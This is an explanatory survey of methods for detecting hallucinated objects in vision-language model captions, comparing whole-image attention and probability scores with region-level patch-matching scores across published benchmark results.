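# Combining whole-image and region-level signals to detect hallucinated objects in vision-language models

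## What a hallucination detector has to do, and what it can read

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. When a user asks for a description of a photograph, the model sometimes names an object that is not in it. Researchers call this object hallucination and distinguish it from mistakes about the colour, number or position of an object that is present.

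Object hallucination predates today's models. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied small captioning networks and found a hallucinated object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. The larger models that followed were often worse. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), 32.7% of the short captions from LLaVA, an early open VLM, named an object that was not in the image. Recent open models still hallucinate objects. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the hallucinated share of individual object mentions in long descriptions ranged from 15.1% for Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it to 26.2% for the older InstructBLIP-7B. Such errors matter most to readers who cannot check the image, and many visually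 impaired users of automatic captions prefer a correct caption to a complete one.

### The task

A detector works on one object mention at a time, that is, on a word in the generated text that names an object. Park and Li (2025), in *GLSIM*, define the job compactly. Let x stand for the image together with the instruction, and o for the object mention. The detector computes a score s(o, x) between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold τ:

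G(o, x) = 1 (real) if s(o, x) ≥ τ, and G(o, x) = 0 (hallucinated) otherwise.

The detector has no list of what the image contains, so the score must come from other evidence. A higher threshold τ flags more mentions, which catches more hallucinations but also wrongly flags more real objects. The direction of the scale is a convention. Park and Li's score rises with the evidence that the object is present, while Chen and colleagues reverse every score so that a high value means a likely hallucination.

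VLMs write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a name such as "dining table" covers several tokens. Both groups score the first token of the name. Park and Li also tried the last token and the average over all of them, and on two models the result changed by less than one percentage point. Both groups also score only an object's first mention in a caption, because a user wants to know whether the object is there at all.

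### From picture to word

A typical VLM has an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. In LLaVA-1.5, which most of these experiments use, they run in that order.

1. The image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.
2. The connecting network converts each patch's vector into the format of the language model. The results are the image tokens, v₁ to v_N. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 of them.
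3. The prompt tokens, which carry the instruction ("Describe this image in detail"), follow the image tokens in a single sequence.
4. The language model passes the sequence through a stack of layers, 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version. Each layer gives every token a new hidden vector, written h_l for layer l. To build it, the layer mixes in information from other positions by means of attention: for each token, a set of weights that add up to 1 and fix how much each earlier position contributes. Every layer has several such sets, called heads.
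5. The output layer turns the last hidden vector into one number, a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the step.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden vector can contain information only from those. In LLaVA the image comes before the instruction and the caption, so the vectors at the image tokens contain no information from either. The vector at the last prompt token can draw on the image and the instruction but not the caption. The vector at an object word also draws on the prefix, which is the text the model has already generated. A detector that uses this vector may therefore pick up the influence of earlier words when it was meant to pick up that of the image.

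Chen and colleagues sort detectors by the access they need to the model. Black-box detectors use only the output text or the word probabilities, while white-box detectors use hidden vectors or attention.

| Place in the model | What a detector can read there | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Output text | The words and their order | Black-box |
| Output layer | The probability of the object word and of its rivals | Black-box |
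| Image tokens | A hidden vector for each patch at each layer | White-box |
| Last prompt token | A hidden vector at each layer, formed before the caption starts | White-box |
| Object word | A hidden vector at each layer, formed after the prefix | White-box |
| Attention | Weights from the object word to the patches and to earlier words | White-box |

The model computes all of these quantities while it writes its caption, so reading them takes almost no extra time. Other detectors take longer because they ask the model a second question or run another model.

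### Cosine similarity and the logit lens

Two tools turn hidden vectors into scores. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

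The logit lens reads a hidden vector as a probability distribution over words by passing it through the model's own output layer. Interpretability researchers first used it on the middle layers of text-only models. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied it to image tokens:

probabilities = softmax(W_U · h_l(v_i))

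Here W_U is the output layer's matrix, with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry.

A toy model has hidden vectors of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words. The rows of its output layer are (1, 0) for "cake", (0, 1) for "table" and (−1, 0) for "dog". Patch A has the hidden vector (2, 1), so its logits are 2, 1 and −2, and softmax gives "cake" 0.72, "table" 0.27 and "dog" 0.01. Patch B has the vector (1, 2), so its logits are 1, 2 and −1, and softmax gives "table" 0.71. Going by the lens, a table is more likely to be in B than in A.

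Suppose the model now writes "table", with the hidden vector (0, 3) at that word. Its cosine similarity is 3 / (√5 × 3) = 0.45 with patch A and 6 / (√5 × 3) = 0.89 with patch B. Cosine similarity and the lens both rank patch B above patch A, but they measure different things. If patch B's vector were doubled to (2, 4), the cosine similarity would stay at 0.89 because the direction would not change, but the lens's probability for "table" would rise to 0.88. The lens's probabilities also sum to 1, so "cake" and "table" must share that total in a patch that shows a cake on a table.

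Nobody trained LLaVA to make image tokens legible in this way, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether they are. They had two VLMs caption 5,000 photographs from COCO, a large dataset with human labels for 80 kinds of object. For each kind, they took the highest probability the lens gave it across all patches and layers. Objects in the picture tended to get higher values than absent ones, and in LLaVA the high values fell on the patches where the object was visible.

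### Why models name absent objects

Some objects usually appear together, and models learn these associations. Li and colleagues examined what four VLMs hallucinated in images that contain a dining table. On average, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects, depending on the model, were among the ten kinds that most often appear with a dining table. Frequency alone explains part of this, since the ten most common objects overall made up 42% to 55% of hallucinations across all images. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) compared objects absent from the image and found much higher logits for those that often appear with an object that is present.

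The text a model has already generated also influences which objects it names next. In Rohrbach and colleagues' captions, "sitting" and "top" often came just before a hallucinated dining table, as in a person sitting at one or an object on top of one. The same researchers barred a captioning model from naming absent objects and compared its sentences with the unrestricted ones. After a hallucinated word, the rest of the sentence differed 47.3% of the time, and one error could lead to another, as when a false "cat" led to a false "chair". Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, suggest that such errors accumulate as a description grows, and *Watch Closely* (2025) adds that the image makes up a shrinking share of the model's input.

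Chen and colleagues test the prefix's influence directly. They keep the caption, replace the picture with a blank grey one, and check whether the model still predicts the hallucinated word. If it does, the model did not need the image to predict that word. But the test cannot separate the prefix's influence from that of learned associations between objects. A caption that already mentions a cake and candles can by itself lead the model to predict a table, through the same associations that the photograph would have triggered.

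The third cause lies in the visual features. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, asked LLaVA-1.5 yes-or-no questions about objects and measured the cosine similarity between image and text vectors. It averaged 0.158 where the model answered correctly and −0.122 where it hallucinated. They also mapped which parts of the picture drove the answer in 500 hallucinated and 500 correct cases. When the object was absent, the maps were more concentrated in the hallucinated cases (6.2% lower entropy, a measure of spread), possibly because the model mistook an irrelevant region for the object. Degrading the visual encoding with noise, blurring or a weaker encoder cut accuracy from 0.842 to between 0.739 and 0.822. A stronger encoder raised it only to 0.864, so most of the errors remained.

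Researchers still disagree about how much object hallucination comes from the vision encoder and how much from the language model. *NoLan* (2026) took questions on which LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated and tested its CLIP encoder alone, which could usually tell whether the object was there. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* found similar evidence in the language model, where simple classifiers trained on the hidden vectors identified whether objects were present with over 95% accuracy. It concludes that the output layer fails to use the information in those vectors. These results are encouraging for white-box detection, since a model's internal states may contain the right evidence even when its output is wrong. But *NoLan* chose the absent objects in its test at random, and a random object rarely suits the scene or resembles anything in it. An encoder that can rule out a giraffe in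 a kitchen may still mistake one brown leather object for another.

### Two examples: a dining table and a handbag

Park and Li illustrate the difficulty with two captions. In one, a VLM describing a birthday party mentions a "dining table" that isn't in the picture. In the other, the model names a "handbag" where the image shows a motorcycle's leather seat.

A global score measures how well an object mention agrees with the image or scene as a whole. In the party example, the score for "dining table" is wrongly high because cakes and guests often appear with tables in the training data. A local score measures how well particular regions support the mention. It is correctly low here because even the patches most like a dining table are a poor match.

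The scores are reversed for the handbag. The global score is low because a handbag has little to do with a motorcycle. The local score is high because the leather on the seat looks enough like a bag.

Park and Li suggest that learned co-occurrence likely explains the table and misleading features likely explain the handbag, but they did not test these explanations. Two chosen pictures also cannot show how often either failure happens. The examples do not cover the influence of the prefix, which can raise either score if the score relies on the hidden vector at the object word.

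Both scores can also flag real objects as hallucinated. A global score may reject a surfboard in a kitchen because it is out of place, even though it is clearly visible. A distant car that fills only a few patches gives a local score little evidence, and *Watch Closely* lists small objects among the things that VLMs perceive badly. A useful detector has to accept these real objects while rejecting the hallucinated table and handbag.

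A fused score combines a global score and a local score into one number. The hope is that when one score is wrong, the other will be right by a wide enough margin to correct it.

### Labels and measures

To test a detector, researchers need to know which object mentions are real. Most use the labelling method from CHAIR, a measure that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in their captioning study. The method splits a caption into words, makes each word singular, and matches it against a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 objects, so that "player" counts as "person". It handles compound names separately, so that "hot dog" doesn't count as "dog". It labels a mention as real if the object appears in the image's human-made labels or in any of its human-written captions, and as hallucinated if it appears in neither.

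Rohrbach and colleagues needed both COCO's object outlines and its captions because each has gaps. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which captioners call "table", and captioners leave out much of what they see. With either source alone, the method marked more real objects as hallucinated. Using both still leaves some errors. Chen and colleagues dropped the word "orange" from their tests because it usually meant the colour.

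With labels in hand, a researcher can ask how well a score ranks mentions. Suppose two captions, one of the party and one of the motorcycle, contain six mentions between them, and a detector gives these invented scores:

| Mention | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| motorcycle | real | 0.9 |
| cake | real | 0.8 |
| dining table | hallucinated | 0.7 |
| person (party) | real | 0.6 |
| person (street) | real | 0.5 |
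| handbag | hallucinated | 0.3 |

A threshold of 0.4 catches the handbag but misses the table. Raising it to 0.75 catches both but also wrongly flags two real people. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice of threshold by measuring the chance that the detector ranks a random real mention above a random hallucinated one. Four real and two hallucinated mentions make eight pairs. All four real mentions score above the handbag, but only the motorcycle and the cake score above the table. Six of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

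AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected mentions that belong to the class the researcher is looking for, and recall is the share of that class found so far. The area is commonly computed by going down the ranking and averaging the precision at each member of the class. With real mentions as the class, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/5, and the AUPR is 89%. With hallucinated mentions as the class, the ranking starts from the lowest score, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the AUPR is 75%. The same detector gets different scores because AUPR depends on which class is chosen and how common it is. Random guessing would score about 67% for real mentions and 33% for hallucinated ones.

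Published AUPR figures are easy to misread because papers differ in which class they count as positive. Park and Li count real mentions as positive, while Chen and colleagues count hallucinated ones. Both tested Park and Li's detector on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 5,000 COCO images and got nearly the same AUROC, 83.7% and 83.5%, but their AUPR figures were 94.2% and 60.7%. The 94.2% is less impressive than it looks, because 78% of the mentions in that test were real and guessing would score about 78%. In the second test, guessing would score 25%.

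The guessing level also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the captions grew longer and the share of mentions that were hallucinated rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

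## The view that signals from the whole image or output are enough

A detector can judge whether a mentioned object is hallucinated without locating it in the image. As a VLM writes a caption, it assigns each word a probability and divides its attention between the image and the text. A single number derived from either the probabilities or the attention may be enough to distinguish objects that are in the image from hallucinated ones.

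The case for using only signals from the whole image or output is mostly practical, because they need few computing resources. In *PAS*, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how much memory detectors need on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Running the model and reading its word probabilities took 16 GB, and adding up attention weights took 18 GB. Park and Li's fused score took 19 GB, and a detector that applies the logit lens to every patch at every layer took 30 GB.

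Coarse scores also have few settings. The probability scores have none and the attention sums have one or two, while Park and Li's score has four. Finally, a whole-image sum does not depend on choosing the right region. When Park and Li tried three ways of choosing the patches for their local score, its AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B ranged from 66.3% to 78.8%.

### The probability of the word

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an object word o measures how unlikely the model found it:

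NLL(o) = −log p(o | image, instruction, prefix)

Using the negative natural logarithm, a word with probability 0.9 scores 0.11 and a word with probability 0.1 scores 2.30. A high score suggests a hallucination, on the theory that a model assigns lower probabilities to objects that are not in the image.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about the whole choice, whichever word it then wrote:

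H = −Σ_w p(w | image, instruction, prefix) log p(w | image, instruction, prefix)

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. Suppose the model writes "table" with probability 0.6. The NLL of "table" is 0.51 however the remaining 0.4 is distributed. The entropy is 0.67 if "chair" has all of the remaining probability, and 1.50 if eight other words have 0.05 each.

Both numbers combine uncertainty about the object with uncertainty about the wording. A model may split probability between "couch" and "sofa" even when it assigns little probability to any other object. The opposite error, in which the preceding text alone can make a hallucinated word very probable, is more serious.

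Park and Li list NLL and entropy as "global" scores, but neither measures how well the word matches the scene. The image and the prefix both affect the model's prediction, and therefore the scores, so we can't tell from the scores which of the two made the word likely.

### Attention to the image: SVAR

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how much attention an object word gives to the picture. For head h in layer l, they add up the attention weights A from the word to all N image tokens, and call the result the visual attention ratio:

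VAR_l,h(o) = Σ_i A_l,h(o, v_i), for i = 1 to N

The Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR) averages this over the H heads of each layer and adds up layers 5 to 18:

SVAR(o) = (1/H) Σ_l Σ_h VAR_l,h(o), for l = 5 to 18 and h = 1 to H

A word's attention weights in one head add up to 1, so each layer can contribute at most 1 and the maximum SVAR is 14. A high SVAR suggests a real object.

The researchers chose the layers by studying LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. Object words attended steadily to the image in layers 5 to 26. In layers 5 to 18, the logit lens mostly returned words unrelated to the image patches, while in layers 19 to 26 the words matched what the patches showed. The researchers concluded that the object word collects visual information in the earlier layers and that the model interprets it in the later ones. They expected this collection to be weak for hallucinated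 objects.

In a test of this, the model described 2,000 COCO images, producing 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated mentions. The average SVAR was 1.70 for real mentions and 1.25 for hallucinated ones, so the image received about 12% of the attention per layer for real mentions and 9% for hallucinated ones. As a detector, SVAR reached an AUROC of about 74%. Its AUPR was 88% with real mentions as the positive class, compared with 70% for guessing.

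The same experiment showed that summing the attention values loses a lot of information. Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the separate values for every head, using 80% of the mentions for training and the rest for testing. With layers 5 to 18, it reached an AUROC of 90.2% without any information about which patches received the attention. A whole-image signal can therefore hold far more information than its total does. But the network did almost as well with layers 0 to 4, at 89.6%. That gap means little on a test set of about 1,250 mentions, so it only weakly supports the idea that layers 5 to 18 are special.

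How well SVAR works also depends on how the model distributes its attention. Shikra, another VLM of the same size, puts roughly half its attention on the image in the corresponding layers whether the object is real (53%) or hallucinated (49%). Jiang, Chen and colleagues suggest that this consistently high attention makes the score less effective, and they concede that their method for choosing the layers is somewhat subjective.

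### Attention to the text: PAS

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues looked at the prefix instead of the picture. If a hallucinated word comes from the prefix, they reasoned, the picture should make little difference to the prediction. They express this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the picture reduces uncertainty about the next word Y:

I(image; Y | prefix, instruction) = H(Y | prefix, instruction) − H(Y | prefix, instruction, image)

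The second entropy comes straight from the model. The first requires a prediction that doesn't depend on any particular picture, estimated by keeping the prefix, swapping in other photographs and averaging the predictions. This estimate used one photograph for each kind of object in the dataset, so COCO required 80 extra runs.

In an invented example, "table" has a probability of 0.60 with the party photograph and an average of 0.58 with other photographs. The party photograph barely changed the probability, so the word is suspect. If "motorcycle" goes from 0.02 with other photographs to 0.70 with the right one, the model clearly used the image.

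Across three VLMs and two datasets, COCO and Pascal VOC, the entropy difference averaged an AUROC of 74.5%. Another version, which compared the object word's logit with and without the right picture, averaged 82.2%. It may have done better because the entropy difference misses cases where the picture changes which word is likely but not how certain the model is.

Dozens of extra runs per caption are impractical, so the researchers replaced them with the Prelim Attention Score (PAS). "Prelim" is their name for the prefix. PAS adds up the attention from the object word to every earlier token j of the caption, averaged over the heads of one layer:

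PAS(o) = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_j A_l,h(o, y_j)

The default is the first layer, l = 0, which tended to work best. A high PAS suggests a hallucination. PAS had an average AUROC of 85.0%, better than any of the swapping methods, although the logit comparison did better on both datasets for MiniGPT-4, one of the three VLMs. The decoding method made little difference on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where AUROCs ranged from 83.5% to 84.2% across four methods.

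PAS contains no measurement of how well the object matches the picture, so it is not an image score either. It is related to one, because the attention an object word gives to the image, the instruction, the prefix and the marker at the start of the text must add up to 1. More attention to the prefix leaves less for everything else. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested each share as a detector on COCO, again in the first layer:

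| Attention to | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix (PAS) | 84.2% | 85.6% | 84.5% |
| Instruction | 83.9% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Image | 84.1% | 85.3% | 77.0% |
| Start marker | 83.1% | 85.4% | 82.1% |

They argue that attention to the prefix is the more direct sign that a model has stopped relying on the image. Shikra's results in the image column support this, but the other two models' results do not, because attention to a start marker with no content is nearly as good a signal as attention to the prefix. The prefix's share of attention may also rise only because the object comes later in the caption.

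PAS is untested outside image description. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues name question answering as the next case to try, but PAS has an obvious gap there because a single-word answer has an empty prefix, so its PAS is always zero.

### Attention sinks and scattered attention

Attention to the picture is often not attention to evidence, although SVAR treats it as such. An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention while carrying little information. In text-only models, the start marker and punctuation are often sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports sinks among the image tokens of VLMs. In a picture where LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned a knife and a cup, the model attended strongly to the same irrelevant patches for both words.

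The cause lies in the patches' hidden vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, two particular entries of the vector become very large at the sinks, as they do at the start marker. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if either entry is at least 20 times the vector's root-mean-square value, a measure of the typical size of its entries. When they removed the visual sinks, the model performed about as well as before, even though it had given them a lot of attention.

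The made-up numbers below illustrate how this affects a sum for a picture with four patches. In each row, one head puts 20% of its attention on the picture.

| Mention | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 (sink) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake (real, in patch 1) | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| table (hallucinated) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| chair (hallucinated) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

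The total attention to the image is the same for all three words. For "cake", it falls on the patch that shows the cake. For "table", it is spread thinly across the image, and for "chair", it falls on a patch that doesn't show a chair. *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) bases its main objection to whole-image measures on scattered attention like that for "table". A measure of spread would flag "table" but miss "chair", because the attention for "chair" is as concentrated as it is for "cake".

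Jiang, Chen and colleagues saw something similar in their examples. For a real bus, the heads all attended to parts of the bus, but for hallucinated people, the heads attended to several unrelated objects. SVAR loses this difference because it averages over the heads.

Sinks do less damage than the example suggests if they take a constant share of attention. A sink that took 10% of the attention from every object word would raise every score by the same amount and leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. It causes errors only if its share varies between mentions for reasons unrelated to the object. Kang and colleagues showed that the sinks stay in the same places, but their share could still vary. Park and Li cite sinks as a weakness of SVAR but did not test whether removing them improved the score.

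A more serious objection is that the difference in attention may not exist. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found that real and hallucinated objects receive equally strong visual attention in the middle-to-late layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the paper's supplement extends the analysis to three more models. Those layers may not be the ones SVAR uses, so the two results could both hold. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, did examine layers 5 to 18, using the 20 most attended patches, and found that the gap often vanished or reversed when they compared words at the same position in the caption. They suggest attention sinks as one possible reason hallucinated words attend so strongly to the image.

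### Why simple sums remain hard to beat

Defenders of coarse scores can answer that a detector should be judged by its results. Three groups tested these detectors on LLaVA-1.5-7B, each with 5,000 COCO images. Their AUROCs were:

| Detector | Park and Li | Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 63.7% | 56.5% | 72.4% |
| Entropy | 64.0% | 71.7% | 73.4% |
| SVAR | 74.7% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
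| PAS | not tested | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| Park and Li's fused score | 83.7% | 64.1% | 83.5% |

The third column is the most useful because Chen and colleagues had no detector of their own, whereas the other groups' own detectors each scored highest in their own tests. Chen and colleagues reproduced the strong results for both PAS and the fused score, so the 64.1% in the middle column is probably due to a problem with how Hoang-Xuan and colleagues ran the fused score. PAS's 20-point lead in that test should therefore not count in its favour. SVAR scored about six points higher in Chen and colleagues' test than in Park and Li's, which reduces the fused score's lead over it from 9.0 points to 2.4.

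Across the six VLMs that Chen and colleagues tested, the simple attention sums scored slightly higher than the fused score. SVAR averaged 81.3% and PAS 81.2%, against 79.5% for the fused score, though SVAR's lead came partly from newer models. NLL and entropy averaged only 70.3% and 71.9%. The view that whole-image or output signals are enough therefore holds for the attention sums but not for the probability scores. However, a detector that used only the word's position in the caption averaged 80.5%, less than a point below both attention sums.

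The sums also need some tuning. For models that the original papers had not covered, Chen and colleagues chose the layers by testing settings on 500 labelled images. The best range for SVAR was layers 1 to 7 on InstructBLIP-7B and 2 to 21 on Qwen3VL-8B, while the best layer for PAS was 0 on InstructBLIP-7B and 14 on Qwen3VL-8B. This search is still much smaller than the one for the fused score, which requires choosing two layers, a number of patches and a weight.

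## The view that only evidence from a specific region counts

Nguyen and colleagues criticize whole-image totals because many weak matches can add up to a high score. They argue that the name of a real object should match the particular patches that show it, and that a hallucinated name has no such patches.

If no region matches the word, the object is probably absent. A match is weaker evidence that the object is present, because the region may only resemble it, as the leather motorcycle seat resembled a handbag.

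### The best-matching patch

The simplest region-based detectors score every patch and keep the highest value. Internal Confidence, from Jiang and colleagues, is the highest probability that the logit lens gives to the object word at any image token and layer:

IC(o) = max over l and i of softmax(W_U · h_l(v_i))_o

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score is the highest of 576 × 32 = 18,432 probabilities. If an object's name has several tokens, the score uses the token with the highest probability. This adds noise because different names can share a token.

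Jiang and colleagues tested the score on objects that two VLMs mentioned in captions of 5,000 COCO images. Its AUROC was 45% higher in relative terms than that of the word's output probability on LLaVA, and 50% higher on InstructBLIP. Chen and colleagues found a much smaller advantage over negative log-likelihood (NLL), with 78.6% against 72.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 88.1% against 81.1% on InstructBLIP-7B. The baseline may explain part of the difference, because Jiang and colleagues used the highest output probability among the tokens in an object's name. Once a model has written "dining", it is nearly certain to write "table" next, whether or not the image shows one.

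Two other experiments suggest that the lens picks up real visual evidence. Jiang and colleagues used LLaVA's lens probabilities to mark which pixels belonged to an object, and got 76.2% of pixels right, compared with 67.3% using the model's attention. They also tried to erase objects by removing each image token's component along the object word's vector. This removed 86.0% of hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions but only 6.9% of real ones, so hallucinated objects seem to leave a weaker trace in the image tokens. However, the researchers chose the settings for their effect on hallucinated objects, which may exaggerate the contrast.

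Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, object that the lens compares patches with a fixed vector for each vocabulary entry, whatever the sentence is about. If a model wrongly describes someone's hair as green and the person's jacket is green, the lens finds "green" in the picture and accepts the answer. Their alternative, Contextual Lens, uses the hidden vector that the model formed at the word itself:

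CL(o) = max over i of cos(h_m(o), h_l(v_i))

The word's vector comes from layer m and the patch vectors come from layer l, and the two layers can differ. If an answer has several tokens, the method averages their vectors.

On Qwen2-VL-7B, Contextual Lens reached a mean average precision of 0.911 for questions about attributes such as colour, compared with 0.830 for the logit lens and 0.812 for guessing. It did worse than output probabilities on counting (0.889 against 0.956), since a patch showing a car doesn't resemble the word "two". In one picture, the wrong number of people scored 0.892 and the right number 0.891. Phukan and colleagues left out the benchmark's questions about whether objects exist, so these results provide little evidence about object hallucination.

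Chen and colleagues did test both methods on object mentions. Their AUROCs are below, with SVAR, the sum of attention to the whole image, for comparison:

| Model | Internal Confidence | Contextual Lens | SVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.6% | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.8% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.1% | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 69.1% | 67.4% | 79.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.1% | 69.6% | 81.0% |
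| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 69.8% | 53.9% | 76.2% |
| Average | 76.2% | 73.2% | 81.3% |

The best-matching patch was a worse predictor of hallucination than SVAR's attention sum in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and on Gemma, Contextual Lens was barely better than guessing. Some of SVAR's lead may come from the position of the word in the caption. Position cannot help Internal Confidence, because the image tokens it reads come before the caption.

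### Scattered attention and weak matches

Nguyen and colleagues use more of the map than its highest point. Their Attention Dispersion Score (ADS) measures how widely an object word's attention is scattered over the image. For each layer, the calculation has five steps:

1. Average the attention from the word to each patch over all heads.
2. Keep the 10% of patches with the most attention, which is about 58 of LLaVA's 576. The other patches are the background.
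3. Join kept patches that touch at a side or a corner into blobs, and drop blobs below a minimum size. This is meant to remove attention sinks, which are often isolated patches.
4. Add up the attention in the remaining blobs. Call this the blob mass, m.
5. Rescale the attention on the background patches so that it sums to 1, compute its entropy, and divide by the logarithm of the total number of patches. The result, H, is near 0 if one background patch has almost all of the attention and near 1 if the attention is evenly spread.

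The score combines the last two results:

ADS = (1 − m) × H

A high ADS suggests a hallucination. Suppose a real "cake" has a blob mass of 0.15 and a background entropy of 0.90. Its ADS is (1 − 0.15) × 0.90 ≈ 0.77. A hallucinated "table" with scattered attention may have no blob large enough to keep, so its blob mass is 0 and, with an entropy of 0.97, its ADS is also 0.97. If a hallucinated "chair" has its attention concentrated on a single sink, the filter drops the sink and the blob mass is again 0. With an entropy of 0.95, its ADS is 0.95, so the score still flags the chair.

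ADS contains some whole-image information. m is a sum of ordinary attention weights, so it tends to rise with a word's total attention to the image, which is what SVAR measures.

The second score, Cross-modal Grounding Consistency (CGC), measures how well the word matches its best patches. At each layer, it averages the k highest cosine similarities between the word's vector and the patch vectors:

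CGC(o) = (1/k) Σ_i cos(h_l(o), h_l(v_i)), over the k most similar patches

By default, k is 5% of the patches, or about 29 in LLaVA. A high CGC suggests that the object is real. Because CGC averages over the k best patches, one accidental match affects it less than it affects Contextual Lens. Park and Li's local score also averages over the best patches.

The two scores can disagree because a word's attention may be concentrated on a region that does not match it, or scattered even though some patches match it well. Nguyen and colleagues therefore expect each score to catch errors that the other misses.

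### Results with trained classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues had three VLMs describe 4,000 COCO images and used 90% of the images for training and 10% for testing. They gave GPT-4o COCO's object list and the human captions and had it label the objects. The prompt in their supplement applies CHAIR's rule to any object, not only COCO's 80 kinds, so GPT-4o could mark a real lamp as hallucinated if no caption mentioned it.

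For each score, they trained a linear classifier on the values from all layers. They then trained stronger classifiers on both sets of values together, of which XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, did best overall. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Model | ADS, linear | CGC, linear | Both, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
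| InternVL-2.5-8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

All of these detectors were trained on labelled examples, whereas Internal Confidence and Contextual Lens need at most a choice of layers. The results in the last column also benefit from a more flexible classifier. In a separate comparison on InternVL, CGC alone reached an F1 of 0.90, and adding ADS did not change it.

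Much of the accuracy comes from learning how to weigh the layers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ADS had an AUROC of 85.8% with all layers, but 64.6% to 72.4% with any one of four groups of layers. CGC's AUROC fell from 84.4% to between 68.8% and 76.5%. Among the four groups, layers 6 to 12 worked best for both scores, and the last group, layers 25 to 33, was second best for CGC, although Nguyen and colleagues consider the middle layers the most informative. A concentrated attention map or a close match in any one part of the network is therefore only a moderate sign that an object is real.

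The advantage over whole-image signals is also uncertain. In the main comparison on LLaVA, the combined detector had an AUROC of 88% and SVAR had 75%. In the supplement, a small neural network trained only on SVAR's attention features reached 85.1%, and adding ADS and CGC raised this to 89.4%. On Qwen, SVAR had 68% in the main comparison, but the network trained on its features reached 87.9% in the supplement, and 90.3% with ADS and CGC added. The supplement's gains of 4.3 points on LLaVA and 2.4 on Qwen are probably the better measure of what region-level evidence adds, because they come from adding the new scores to a strong whole-image detector.

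The detector did less well on yes-or-no questions. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in the image, it had an AUROC of 75% with LLaVA-1.5-7B, just two points above the best earlier detector. Only 217 of the more than 3,500 answers in the test were hallucinated.

### Grouping patches by what they show

Scattered attention does not always mean weak evidence. If a picture shows six cups on different tables, attention to "cup" should be spread out. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, deal with this by grouping patches before they measure the spread. A separate segmentation model, Mask2Former, labels each part of the image as one of C classes, such as "sofa" or "dog". The method then adds up p(c), the share of the word's image attention that falls on each class, and computes the segmentation-based attention entropy (SAE):

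SAE = −(1 / log C) Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

The entropy is 0 if all the attention falls on one class and 1 if every class receives the same share. Six cups count as one class, so they do not raise it. Song and colleagues multiply the result by M, the total attention to the image:

R(o) = M × (1 − SAE)

The method averages R over the heads and middle layers, and a high value suggests a real object. The multiplication already combines whole-image and region-level evidence in a simple way, because R is high only when a word's attention to the image is both strong enough and focused.

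On 1,000 COCO images, R had an AUROC of 76.6% with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 74.9% for SVAR. With the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 75.7% and 74.7%. These small gains suggest that most of R's accuracy comes from the attention total.

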